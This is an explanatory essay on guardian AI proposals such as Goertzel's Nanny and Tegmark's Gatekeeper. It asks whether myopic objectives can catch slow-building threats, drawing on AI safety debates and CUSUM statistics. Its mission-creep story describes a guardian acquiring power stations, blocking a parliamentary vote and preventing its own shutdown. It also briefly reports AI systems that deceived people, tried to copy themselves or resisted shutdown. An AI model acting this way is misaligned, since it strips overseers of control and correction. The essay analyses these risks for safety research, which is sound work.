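# Slow-building and unprecedented threats: can a short-sighted AI guardian stop them?

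## What a guardian AI is and why some want it short-sighted

A guardian AI is an AI system with wide powers whose only task is to prevent catastrophes. It watches for dangers, such as an engineered plague or a rival AI that could seize control of the world, and steps in to stop them. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from writers who expect technology to let small groups do enormous harm and doubt that governments can react fast enough.

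A guardian AI powerful enough to stop any catastrophe is also powerful enough to cause one, and if it plans far ahead, it has reasons to keep gaining power. Some people who think about AI safety therefore favour a short-sighted guardian, which deals with near dangers and gives no weight to the distant future. Critics reply that such a guardian would miss any danger that takes years to grow or is unlike anything on record.

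### The Nanny and the Gatekeeper

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and founder of the company Novamente, gave one of the fullest descriptions of the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a system with "mildly superhuman" intelligence, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical space. It would control a huge force of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. It would calculate which actions best served an explicit list of goals and choose those.

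Several items on that list limit what the Nanny can do. It has strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its instructions. It must also hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

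Other items expand the Nanny's role. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which makes it more than a guardian in the strict sense. It must also prevent the development of any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. This gives it a standing reason to protect its own position.

Goertzel expects a "Singularity", a period in which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world too fast for anyone to follow, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make it go well. The Nanny is meant to delay it while people work on the problem, and then to leave, as a nanny does once the children have grown up. In a journal article the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a version that would prevent the Singularity for ever. He named AI, nanotechnology and synthetic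 biology as the technologies whose destructive potential might lead people to want such protection.

His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor all this and head off the worst of it.
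4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable.

The first four are empirical, and Goertzel calls none of them certain. The fifth is a value judgement. The fourth matters most, because if a safe Nanny is as hard to build as a safe superintelligence, there is no point in building the Nanny first.

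The physicist Max Tegmark described a much narrower guardian in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which sets out twelve possible futures for people and AI. In one of them, people create a superintelligent "Gatekeeper". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its goal as interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. It has no instruction to make anyone healthy or happy, unlike the AIs in two of Tegmark's other scenarios, the Benevolent Dictator, which runs society under strict rules, and the Protector God, which maximises human happiness through interventions discreet enough that many people doubt it exists. Under the Gatekeeper, people live among helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some merge with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

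Even a narrow task can have a large effect on the world, because how much interference is "necessary" depends on how long the prevention has to last. The Gatekeeper needs to shut down only one project to stop a superintelligence that somebody will finish next week, but it may have to restrict computer chips or mathematics to make sure that none appears for a thousand years.

### Is a safe guardian any easier to build?

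Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued against the fourth premise in *Intelligence Explosion*. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they objected that programmers would have to solve most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI" to build a safe Nanny. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humanity however much it improves itself.

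The objection is stronger against some parts of the design than others. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is easier to build mainly because it does not radically rewrite itself. He says that keeping a goal fixed through repeated self-improvement poses "very thorny" problems, which a machine inhibited against rapid change mostly avoids. That seems fair. But somebody still has to state the goals correctly, and some of them are very hard to state. To avoid whatever a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it, the Nanny needs a good model of what billions of people would think about events that have not happened. Goertzel concedes that imprecise goals are a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard is an instruction to stay open-minded, which he grants the Nanny could also misinterpret. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might spot a fatal flaw shortly after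 the Nanny takes charge.

Goertzel defends the plan as the lesser evil. He calls the Nanny odious, says a large part of his own personality rebels against it, and compares it to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary. He thinks the alternatives are worse or unavailable. If one country gave up dangerous research, its competitors would treat that as an opportunity. Selective bans would need an enforcer quicker and cleverer than today's regulators, and nobody knows how to build Friendly AI. The argument is reasonable if the alternatives really are that bad, but it depends on a survey of them from 2011. Goertzel's emphasis has since changed. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he favoured open and decentralised development of advanced AI over control by a few companies, governments or armies.

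### How a guardian outgrows its task

Even if the programmers get past those difficulties and state the goal exactly as they intended, a different problem remains. People who study organisations call it mission creep, the gradual widening of an activity beyond its original task.

Suppose a guardian AI has the goal of minimising the chance of a catastrophe over the next 200 years. Its designers give it the records of every laboratory that handles dangerous germs and the power to close any of them. In its first year, it closes a laboratory with a faulty air filter, and everyone is pleased. Some risk remains because people can also work in garages, so the guardian starts collecting records of who buys laboratory equipment. It then begins reading private messages, which would reveal a plot before anyone bought anything. Each step lowers the risk a little. The reading requires computers and electricity,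 so the guardian acquires data centres and then power stations. A parliament could still vote to cut off its power and leave the world unprotected, so it works to make such a vote impossible. By now, the largest remaining risk it calculates may be that people will switch it off, and it acts to prevent that too.

In this story, each step the guardian takes lowers the number its designers asked it to lower. Because the number never reaches zero, there is always another step to take, even though nothing has malfunctioned and the guardian has no desire for power.

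Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated the general form of this story in letters from the spring of 2012, which Muehlhauser published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or preserving one's own goals, help with a wide range of final goals. He called them convergent instrumental values and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Muehlhauser defends this inference in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He says an intelligent system makes plans rather than only following fixed rules of the form "in situation A, do B", and plans go better with more resources. Designers could add rules against grabbing resources, but he argues that a superhuman planner would do better at its final goal by inventing a way around them.

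Goertzel accepts that such aims would be useful to many agents but denies that the agents people build will therefore pursue them. He says the step from "useful" to "likely" assumes that something like natural selection produces the agents, when careful engineers might build them instead. This is logically right, since a machine may never adopt an aim that would be useful to it.

Short-sightedness helps a guardian less than it helps other machines. An engineer can build a chess program whose goals don't involve power stations, because a chess game ends and very little outside the board affects it, but almost anything in the world can affect the chance of a catastrophe. Goertzel's defence of the Nanny shows the difficulty. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel answers that this holds for systems competing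 with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals. But it would have none because its goals include staying superior for 200 years, and it is hard to see how it could pursue that goal without doing much of what Omohundro feared.

Goertzel himself has some doubt about whether a very intelligent system would keep to its list of goals. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he suspects that no highly intelligent system in the real world can run strictly on explicit goals, because pursuing them takes so much computation, and that such systems may drift from some goals towards others. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, he expected superintelligent systems to leave their explicit goals behind as they modified themselves. The Nanny is only mildly superhuman and may not modify itself quickly, so his proposal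 and his doubt are just about compatible. Still, the doubt is a concern for any plan that relies on a fixed list of goals to keep a guardian within bounds for two centuries.

The same essay mentions an old fictional case of mission creep. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, machines with the goal "to serve and protect and guard men from harm" end up drugging people so that nobody can have harmful thoughts. The novel illustrates how little the wording of a goal has to change for mission creep to occur, but it is not evidence, and human agencies with protective mandates are a better test.

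### Why a short horizon looks like a cure

In the story of the laboratories, the guardian's goal covered 200 years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new surveillance network would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.10 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Over 200 years, the total chance would fall from about 18.1 per cent to about 16.5 per cent, and a guardian that counts the whole period would accept a great deal of disruption for that gain. Over a single week, the network would lower the chance by only about two in a million. If the network takes three years to build, a guardian that counts only the coming week gains nothing by starting.

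Most of the steps in the story, such as acquiring data centres, power stations and influence over parliaments, take effort now and bring benefits later. A guardian that gives no weight to later outcomes has no reason to begin them. Nor does it have a reason to resist a shutdown that its operators have planned for next month. "Short-sighted" has several exact senses, but this is the one that makes the idea attractive, because the designers don't have to foresee and forbid every way of accumulating power if the guardian places no value on power itself.

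A short horizon only partly solves the problem, because it removes the guardian's reason to gather power for later use but not its reason to use the power it already has. A guardian that cares only about the next 24 hours and can lock every door in a city might lock them all if that made the day slightly safer. It might also resist a shutdown planned for that afternoon. The designers would still need a rule about how near and how likely a harm must be before the guardian may act.

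The more serious problem is that the same arithmetic applies to dangers as to power stations. If a catastrophe is ten years away, stopping it today brings no benefit in the coming week.

### Three kinds of threat

Critics of short-sighted guardians have three kinds of danger in mind.

A *slow-building threat* grows for months or years before it does any harm. For example, a rival state might buy a few thousand more computer chips for its own AI each month, until after six years its system can overpower the guardian. There is no emergency on any particular day. When Goertzel considered how his Nanny would notice a technology smarter than itself, he compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. That comparison works as long as the gap in ability stays wide, but a gradual build-up can close it.

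A *stepwise threat* consists of actions that are each harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a crew might take a backup power line out of service for maintenance, a technician might mute an alarm that has been giving false warnings, and a manager might move the most experienced operator to another shift. Each of them could give a good reason, but if all three actions happen on the same evening, one fallen tree can black out a region.

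An *unprecedented threat* is unlike anything in the guardian's records or training data. For example, someone might release a virus that spreads by a route no known virus uses and causes no symptoms for the first month. The guardian may have all the relevant measurements and still have no reason to connect them with disease.

One danger can belong to all three kinds. A rival might spend ten years assembling a new sort of weapon from ordinary parts, and no single purchase would look odd. A dam that weakens over decades is only slow, because engineers have seen dams fail before and nobody is taking steps towards the collapse. The power cut needs only an evening and involves nothing new. The virus could go from a single act of release to a disaster within weeks.

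The three kinds of threat call for different abilities. To catch the weakening dam, a guardian has to compare this year's measurements with those of ten years ago and care about a collapse that may be years away. To catch the power cut, it has to connect what three people did on the same day, which doesn't require a long view. A guardian that gave full weight to the next thousand years could still fail to recognise the virus.

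## Four kinds of short-sightedness and the argument that they make a guardian fail

When people call an AI system "myopic", they may mean that it keeps few records, predicts only the near future, gives distant outcomes no weight, or has orders not to act early. A guardian can have any one of these limits without the others, and each makes it fail in a different way.

### Memory, forecast range, objective horizon and mandate

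A guardian's *memory* is how far back it looks in its observations when deciding what to do. If its memory is 30 days, an observation from 31 days ago doesn't affect what it does today. A guardian with no memory uses only its current sensor readings.

Its *forecast range* is how far ahead it predicts events. A fire sprinkler has no memory or forecast range. It is purely reactive, meaning it responds by a fixed rule to what it detects now.

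Its *objective horizon* is how far ahead outcomes still count in what it tries to achieve. Engineers often set this with a formula from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each. The system learns to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the further away it is. If a step lasts a month and gamma is 0.9, a reward ten months away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value, and one two years away for about 8 per cent. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough effective horizon of 10 months when gamma is 0.9 and 100 months when gamma is 0.99.

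When gamma is 0, every term after the first disappears, so only the present step counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of training myopic optimisation. *Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay by Hubinger and a co-author, calls an agent with this setting "time-limited myopic" and treats it as one type of myopic agent.

A guardian still gives some weight to events beyond its effective horizon. With gamma at 0.9 a month, the effective horizon is ten months, but a loss of 1,000 units two years away still counts as a loss of about 80 today, so the guardian would put a lot of effort into preventing a large enough disaster in two years. With gamma at 0.5, the same loss counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. Gamma shrinks everything at the same distance in the future by the same factor, so designers cannot use it to make a guardian ignore a power station it could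 own in two years but try to prevent a plague that could break out then.

Training a system with gamma at 0 is also easier than being sure that the result is short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Hubinger distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, meaning short-sightedness in how the system reasons. The training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it, and Hubinger concedes that it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

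A guardian's *mandate* is the rule that sets how near and how likely a harm must be before the guardian may act. For example, its makers might allow it to intervene only if it estimates the chance of mass deaths in the next six months at above 5 per cent. A mandate restricts the guardian's actions but does not change its records, predictions or aims.

### Four guardians and one build-up

Suppose a rival company wants enough computer chips to run an AI that could overpower any guardian. It orders a few thousand every month and needs all of them. Each order takes nine months to arrive. A guardian can block new orders, but nobody can cancel an order once the factory has it. The company places its last order in month 15 and switches on its AI when the last chips arrive in month 24. Four different guardians face this build-up, and each lacks one ability but has the others in full.

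The guardian without memory approves each monthly chip order because many honest companies place orders of that size. It does not notice the build-up because it does not remember the earlier orders. It might do better if all the chips were in one building where it could count them, since the count would include chips from earlier orders.

The guardian without forecasts has a complete record of every order. In month 15 it could graph the company's purchases exactly up to that day, but it would not project future ones. Nobody has been harmed yet, and it does not foresee that anybody will be.

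Another guardian remembers everything and predicts the takeover to the day, but its gamma is 0 and its steps last a month. Blocking an order causes trouble this month and brings no benefit until month 24, so the guardian approves the order. Farquhar and colleagues explain that their own myopic agents may "know" how to set up a later gain and still not do it, because they do not "care" about the returns from future actions. The researchers want this indifference because the gains they have in mind come from cheating, but a guardian with the same indifference also ignores future disasters.

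The last guardian remembers, predicts and gives full weight to harm in month 24, but its mandate forbids it to act on any harm more than six months away. It therefore has to wait until month 18, three months after the company places its final order.

The company beats all four guardians, but each guardian needs a different repair. The first needs an archive, the second needs a forecasting model, the third needs a different objective, and the fourth needs somebody to amend its mandate. Only the third repair changes what the guardian is trying to achieve, and it is the most likely to bring back the mission creep that short-sightedness was supposed to prevent.

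### The dilemma

The argument against short-sighted guardians combines failures like these with the worry about mission creep. It has five premises, though the third is really a conclusion from the two before it:

1. To stop some harms, a guardian must begin to act at least a lead time L in advance.
2. A short-sighted guardian acts only on harm that it expects within a time H, and H is shorter than L.
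3. So it acts too late.
4. Lengthening H turns the guardian into a long-horizon consequentialist planner, a system that chooses its actions for their expected effects on the distant future.
5. Such planners are prone to mission creep.

Anyone who accepts all five claims has to choose between a guardian that cannot detect some slow threats and one that may act beyond its task.

The first premise is a modest empirical claim, since it covers only some harms. Lead times vary enormously. An operator can switch a muted alarm back on in seconds, while engineers may need years to replace a weakening dam. In the chip example, L is nine months because an order takes that long.

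Part of the second premise, "acts only on harm that it expects within H", defines "short-sighted". Whether H is shorter than L is a fact about a particular guardian and threat, so the same guardian can be too short-sighted about dams but not about alarms.

The third is arithmetic. Suppose the lead time L is nine months, the guardian's reach H is six months, and the harm is due in month 24. The guardian must begin by month 24 − 9 = 15, but it begins in month 24 − 6 = 18, which is L − H = 3 months late. To be in time, it must satisfy the lead-time condition, H ≥ L. In practice it needs a margin too. If its forecasts can date the harm two months too late, and it takes a month to check its evidence before acting, it needs a reach of 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 months.

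Designers can also meet the condition by shortening L. If the guardian could cancel orders inside the factory, L might drop from nine months to two, and a reach of six months would be more than enough. But this would give the guardian stronger immediate powers, which a short horizon does not restrain.

The second premise also leaves out two possibilities. A guardian might enforce a condition on the present, such as a cap on how many chips one company may hold, without expecting any particular harm. Engineers call such a condition a safety certificate if maintaining it at every moment keeps the system safe later. Or the guardian might act on somebody else's foresight, as the agents of Farquhar and colleagues do when an overseer rewards them for steps that seem likely to be useful later. Either approach would let a short-sighted guardian intervene early, if it can be made to work.

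If the guardian has to act on its own expectation of harm, however, H is the shortest of its forecast range, its objective horizon and the time limit in its mandate. Lengthening the forecast range gives the guardian better information but no new aims. Amending the mandate doesn't add aims either, so it only helps a guardian whose objective already covers month 24 but which lacks permission to act on it. A guardian that blocks an order in month 15 to prevent a takeover in month 24 therefore needs an objective horizon of at least nine months. According to the fourth premise, such a guardian is also a dangerous kind of planner.

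### Why acting early might take a planner

An obvious way to avoid planning is to give the guardian a rule, such as "block any order from a company that has bought chips every month for a year". In a long text conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether rules could replace goals. Ngo suggested that obedience might be as natural a high-level aim for a mind as producing paperclips. Yudkowsky replied by comparing a book of regulations with a hunter-gatherer. He argued that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A rulebook that worked as well as a mind choosing its own actions would therefore need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that".

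Ngo agreed with that much, and the chip example shows why. Once the guardian enforces its rule, the company can split its orders among twelve subsidiaries. If somebody writes a rule about subsidiaries, the company can buy second-hand chips or rent them abroad. Somebody has to anticipate each workaround and write a rule against it before the company thinks of it.

Yudkowsky's alternative to the rulebook is search, in which a system considers possible actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results and picks an action that scores well. He thinks search underlies many abilities that look unrelated, so a system that learns to do one hard thing comes close to doing others. He argues that the makers of a system that drives red cars very well might get it to refuse to drive blue ones, but could not make it incapable of driving them. On this view, a guardian that can outmanoeuvre a determined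 company for two years already has most of the abilities it would need to outmanoeuvre a parliament.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the moderator of that conversation, applied the idea to long tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, people were remarking that language models did not seem to want anything and were bad at long projects. Soares claimed that these are more or less the same fact. A long project in a large and surprising world keeps running into obstacles. A system that turns to a new target at each obstacle will not finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares says a system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People might reasonably start to say that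 a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

Soares adds that a system may pursue a different target from the one its makers trained it for. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control. A system that is good at removing obstacles and has a slightly wrong target may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He admits that the post is vague and offers even less argument for this second claim than for the first.

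The most forceful version of the argument concerns a task very close to a guardian's. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky discusses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that can reason about almost any subject. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute.) He expects that two years after one group can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. So the first group has to perform what he calls a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop all the others. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which people train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and he calls it a slight overestimate of the power required. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, whose only job is to prevent another superintelligence, would have to keep performing a pivotal act indefinitely.

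Yudkowsky then argues that no weak system could do it. If the act needed only abilities that people already have, people could do it now. Since they can't, the AI has to find plans that people could not have found, and for the same reason people can't check those plans by working out all their effects. The AI also can't practise an act like burning every GPU in the world by failing at it a thousand times, so it must reason well in situations far from anything in its training. He thinks such a system will tend to resist correction, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any other task. He reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a formula describing an agent that would accept being switched off but would not seek it, and never found one.

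This is a serious argument, but it is about how hard a task is, while the fourth premise is about how long a task takes, and the two don't always go together. Burning all the GPUs might take a week and still require superhuman planning. Refusing an export licence nine months before a shipment takes foresight, but customs officials could do it. The argument is strongest for a guardian that must beat an opponent about as capable as itself, and that task would be hard even if H were one day.

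### Long tasks without long-range wants

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, but he calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about consequentialism "too sloppy to get to correct conclusions". He expects early powerful systems to carry out large projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining them, at first with many people involved. He also thinks that no single act needs to be pivotal, since many smaller contributions can reduce the danger. In almost every field, he says, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He considers MIRI's failed attempt at a formula weak evidence that the task is impossible, because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely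 solve.

Christiano's picture suits a guardian that works like a large agency. One system counts chips, another estimates what they could run, a third drafts an order to block a sale, and an official signs it. No part has to pursue an outcome nine months away. But such an agency may not be able to keep up with a rival run by a single fast planner.

Christiano also objects to guardians in general. Any power strong enough to stop everyone from having computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. A government might accept a guardian that blocks a chip order but go to war over one that could destroy all the government's chips.

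Commenters on Soares's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* disputed the inference from being able to do long tasks to having wants. Christiano imagines a system that can reliably tell its users which action would produce the most of some quantity X, and considers what happens when someone asks about Y instead. If the system still works towards X, it has a want of its own. If it answers the new question, it is good at working out consequences, and its users decide what it aims at. Another commenter mentions chess programs, which plan many moves ahead but do nothing if you tip over the board.

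Soares had already answered this in an earlier comment quoted in the thread, arguing that the world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. But one commenter says the operators could just ask again whenever something new happens. They could ask the guardian each month which orders to block, and no single answer would need a lasting aim behind it. Someone else replies that the whole arrangement needs examining. A language model that answers questions may have no goal, but the same model could behave very much like an agent with one if a loop keeps prompting it for the next step. And because human involvement slows the process, the owners will be tempted to hand over more and more of the steps.

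Both sides are partly right, because "want" has two senses here. If a system wants whatever it reliably brings about, then a guardian that stops the company despite every trick wants to stop it, and the fourth premise is true almost by definition. But the operators might still be able to redirect that guardian with a new question or switch it off. Mission creep requires a stronger sense of "want", in which the guardian holds on to its aim when its operators try to change it. One comment in the thread calls the shift from the first sense to the second a sleight of hand. That seems a fair criticism of the argument, but it doesn't show that training for long tasks won't produce this resistance, which is an empirical question.

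Measurements so far cover only the ability half of Soares's correlation. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlate at r = 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for AI systems to fix. This fits the idea that coping with obstacles helps with longer jobs, but it is only a correlation between two abilities and doesn't show whether the adaptable systems would resist a change of target. When a commenter under Soares's post asked for predictions that could settle the matter, others answered that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system is a "tool" or an agent.

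Ngo had proposed a different escape in 2021. An agent trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days might reason superbly over that span but forget what it was doing if run for a month, because it never had to learn long-term memory. Yudkowsky considered limits of this sort an obvious precaution. He would restrict the system's "attention window", widen it slowly and stop as soon as it was wide enough for the problem. But he did not think such precautions would make the system safe, because information about the past can leak through whatever the system can still see. He also recalled a language model, Transformer-XL, whose window had stretched from roughly 380 units of text in training to about 4,000 in use. As a guardian, Ngo's agent would have a more basic problem, which it shares with the first guardian. An agent that forgets its own work from last month may also forget what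 the company was doing then.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants more of the fourth premise than the other critics do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepts that people will want some AI systems to pursue results that lie years away, and that those systems will have some incentive to seek power. He thinks reasonably myopic systems could still do a lot of useful work, including monitoring for suspicious behaviour. For work that needs longer-range goals, he distinguishes aiming at an outcome some years off from caring about the whole future of the universe. He also distinguishes a system that always pursues long-range goals from one that does so only when instructed, and would also stop when instructed. Such a system would need other motives strong enough to keep it from breaking the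 law or resisting shutdown while pursuing its goal. Carlsmith admits that those motives would conflict with the goal, and that a clever planner may look for a route to power that its prohibitions don't cover.

His distinction between years and forever matters a great deal for the dilemma. The guardian in the chip example needs to look 12 months ahead, while the objective of the guardian in the story of the laboratories covered 200 years. A 12-month horizon would make mission creep slower and narrower but would not eliminate it. The guardian would have little reason to start building data centres, but it could still be worthwhile to seize an existing one or to block a vote next spring to switch the guardian off.

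The fifth premise, that long-horizon planners are prone to mission creep, is an empirical claim, but nobody has yet given a machine anything like a guardian's powers, so the nearest evidence comes from existing AI systems. Carlsmith notes that some of them have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere or resisted shutdown, and that in some of these cases the system seems only to have been trying to finish its current task. A system can therefore behave this way without a long horizon.

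## Slow change: what a guardian without memory fails to detect

The guardian without memory looks the easiest to repair of the four that the chip company beat. It approved every order because each was an ordinary size, so it needs a way to notice that the orders together run above normal. Factory inspectors have a similar problem, because a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment can spoil goods for weeks without producing an alarming measurement. Statisticians have worked out how much an inspector gains by remembering earlier readings.

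### Two kinds of alarm

Walter Shewhart devised the older alarm at Bell Labs in the 1920s. To use a Shewhart chart, an inspector first establishes a quantity's normal average and its standard deviation, σ (sigma), which measures how widely single readings usually scatter around that average. The basic chart gives an alarm whenever a reading lies more than 3σ from the average, regardless of earlier readings. Bourazas, who teaches statistics at the University of the Aegean, points out in lecture slides that this works well for large, abrupt shifts but does not use valuable information from the recent past.

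In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published an alternative that adds up small deviations, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It keeps one running total, S, and updates it after each reading:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

The S on the right is the old total, and x is how far the new reading lies above the normal average, in standard deviations. The constant k allows for ordinary scatter. When nothing has changed, x averages zero, so subtracting k tends to lower the total. The "max" stops the total from falling below zero, because otherwise a long run of low readings could hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a fixed level, h. The inspector keeps a second total, with the sign of x reversed, to catch falls.

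*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through an example with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The first seven readings come from the normal process, and the average then rises by about 1.3σ before the eighth. The inspector wants to catch shifts of about 1σ, so he or she sets k to half of that, 0.5, and h to 5.

| Reading | Value | x | S |
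|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At reading 8, for example, the new total is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The total passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth after the change. The Shewhart chart signals only when a value is above 65 or below 35, and none is, even among the three later readings the chapter lists. The highest value, at reading 4, came before the change.

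The CUSUM total also gives a rough estimate of the new average, which the chapter puts at 55.2. This is too low because the calculation uses the eleven readings since S was last zero, and six of those came before the shift. The alarm therefore correctly signals a change but gives only a rough idea of its size and timing.

Engineers can make a Shewhart chart more sensitive by adding rules, such as an alarm after seven readings in a row on the same side of the average. Such a rule requires a short memory of past readings, and according to the chapter, these rules greatly increase the number of false alarms.

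### How long each alarm takes

Engineers usually compare alarms by the average number of readings before they go off. The figures below come from the same chapter and from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a page by JMP, a maker of statistical software. In the first row, nothing has changed, so every alarm is false and a larger number is better.

| Shift in the average | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
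|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.5σ | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2.0 |

For a shift of 1σ, the CUSUM is about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. After such a shift, the Shewhart chart's upper limit is still 2σ above the new average, and only about 2.3 per cent of readings fall outside the limits. The average wait is 1 divided by that chance, or about 44 readings, and roughly one shift in ten will go unnoticed for more than 100. The CUSUM total rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading, so it needs about ten readings to reach 5.

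For a shift of 4σ, the Shewhart chart usually gives an alarm on the first reading, while the CUSUM total grows by about 3.5 per reading and normally needs two readings to trigger one. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes the CUSUM as mainly a tool for gradual shifts or trends and adds that it can also beat the Shewhart chart on sudden shifts. On these figures, it does so only for sudden shifts of up to about 2.5σ. Because the two charts have different strengths, factories often run both on the same readings, and a guardian could do the same.

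Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies in the chip market order 2,000 chips a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and that the rival orders exactly 4,000 every month. A Shewhart chart would go off only for an order above 8,000, so it would never flag the rival. The rival's CUSUM total would rise by 0.5 a month and pass 5 in month 11, four months before the final order. If the guardian also watched a thousand honest companies this way, it would get roughly two false alarms a month, assuming their orders vary as the table requires.

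A rival that knew the rule could order 3,000 a month instead. Then x would be 0.5, equal to k, and the total would stay at zero. The rival would need 20 months rather than 15 to order the same 60,000 chips, so the alarm would delay it by five months but would not catch it. The guardian could halve k to 0.25, but then the total would pass 5 only in month 21, just after the last order, and there would be more false alarms. Memory therefore forces an opponent who can choose the pace to go slower, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

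### Memory without concern for the future

Page's rule doesn't refer to the future. It uses no forecast or discount factor, and its alarm means that the readings are currently running above normal. It doesn't need a large archive either. The CUSUM stores only a running total, though that total depends on every reading since it last stood at zero.

A guardian that gives weight only to its present step, however, would have no reason of its own to keep records, because doing so takes some effort now and helps only later. If it could choose how to use its computers, it might stop updating the totals. Short-sighted training alone wouldn't produce the record-keeping, so the designers would have to build it in as a fixed part of the machine that the guardian can't turn off, much as an aircraft's flight recorder runs whether or not the pilot wants it to. That seems feasible.

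The designers must also decide what happens to the total after an alarm. If it returns to zero, the company's recent trouble no longer counts toward the next alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a 1982 proposal by Lucas and Crosier to restart the total at half of h after an engineer adjusts a machine, in case the adjustment failed. This cuts the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. A guardian could do the same for a company with a record of violations.

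Once a guardian has detected a trend, its objective and mandate do affect whether it acts on it.

### How nuclear inspectors look for slow theft

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

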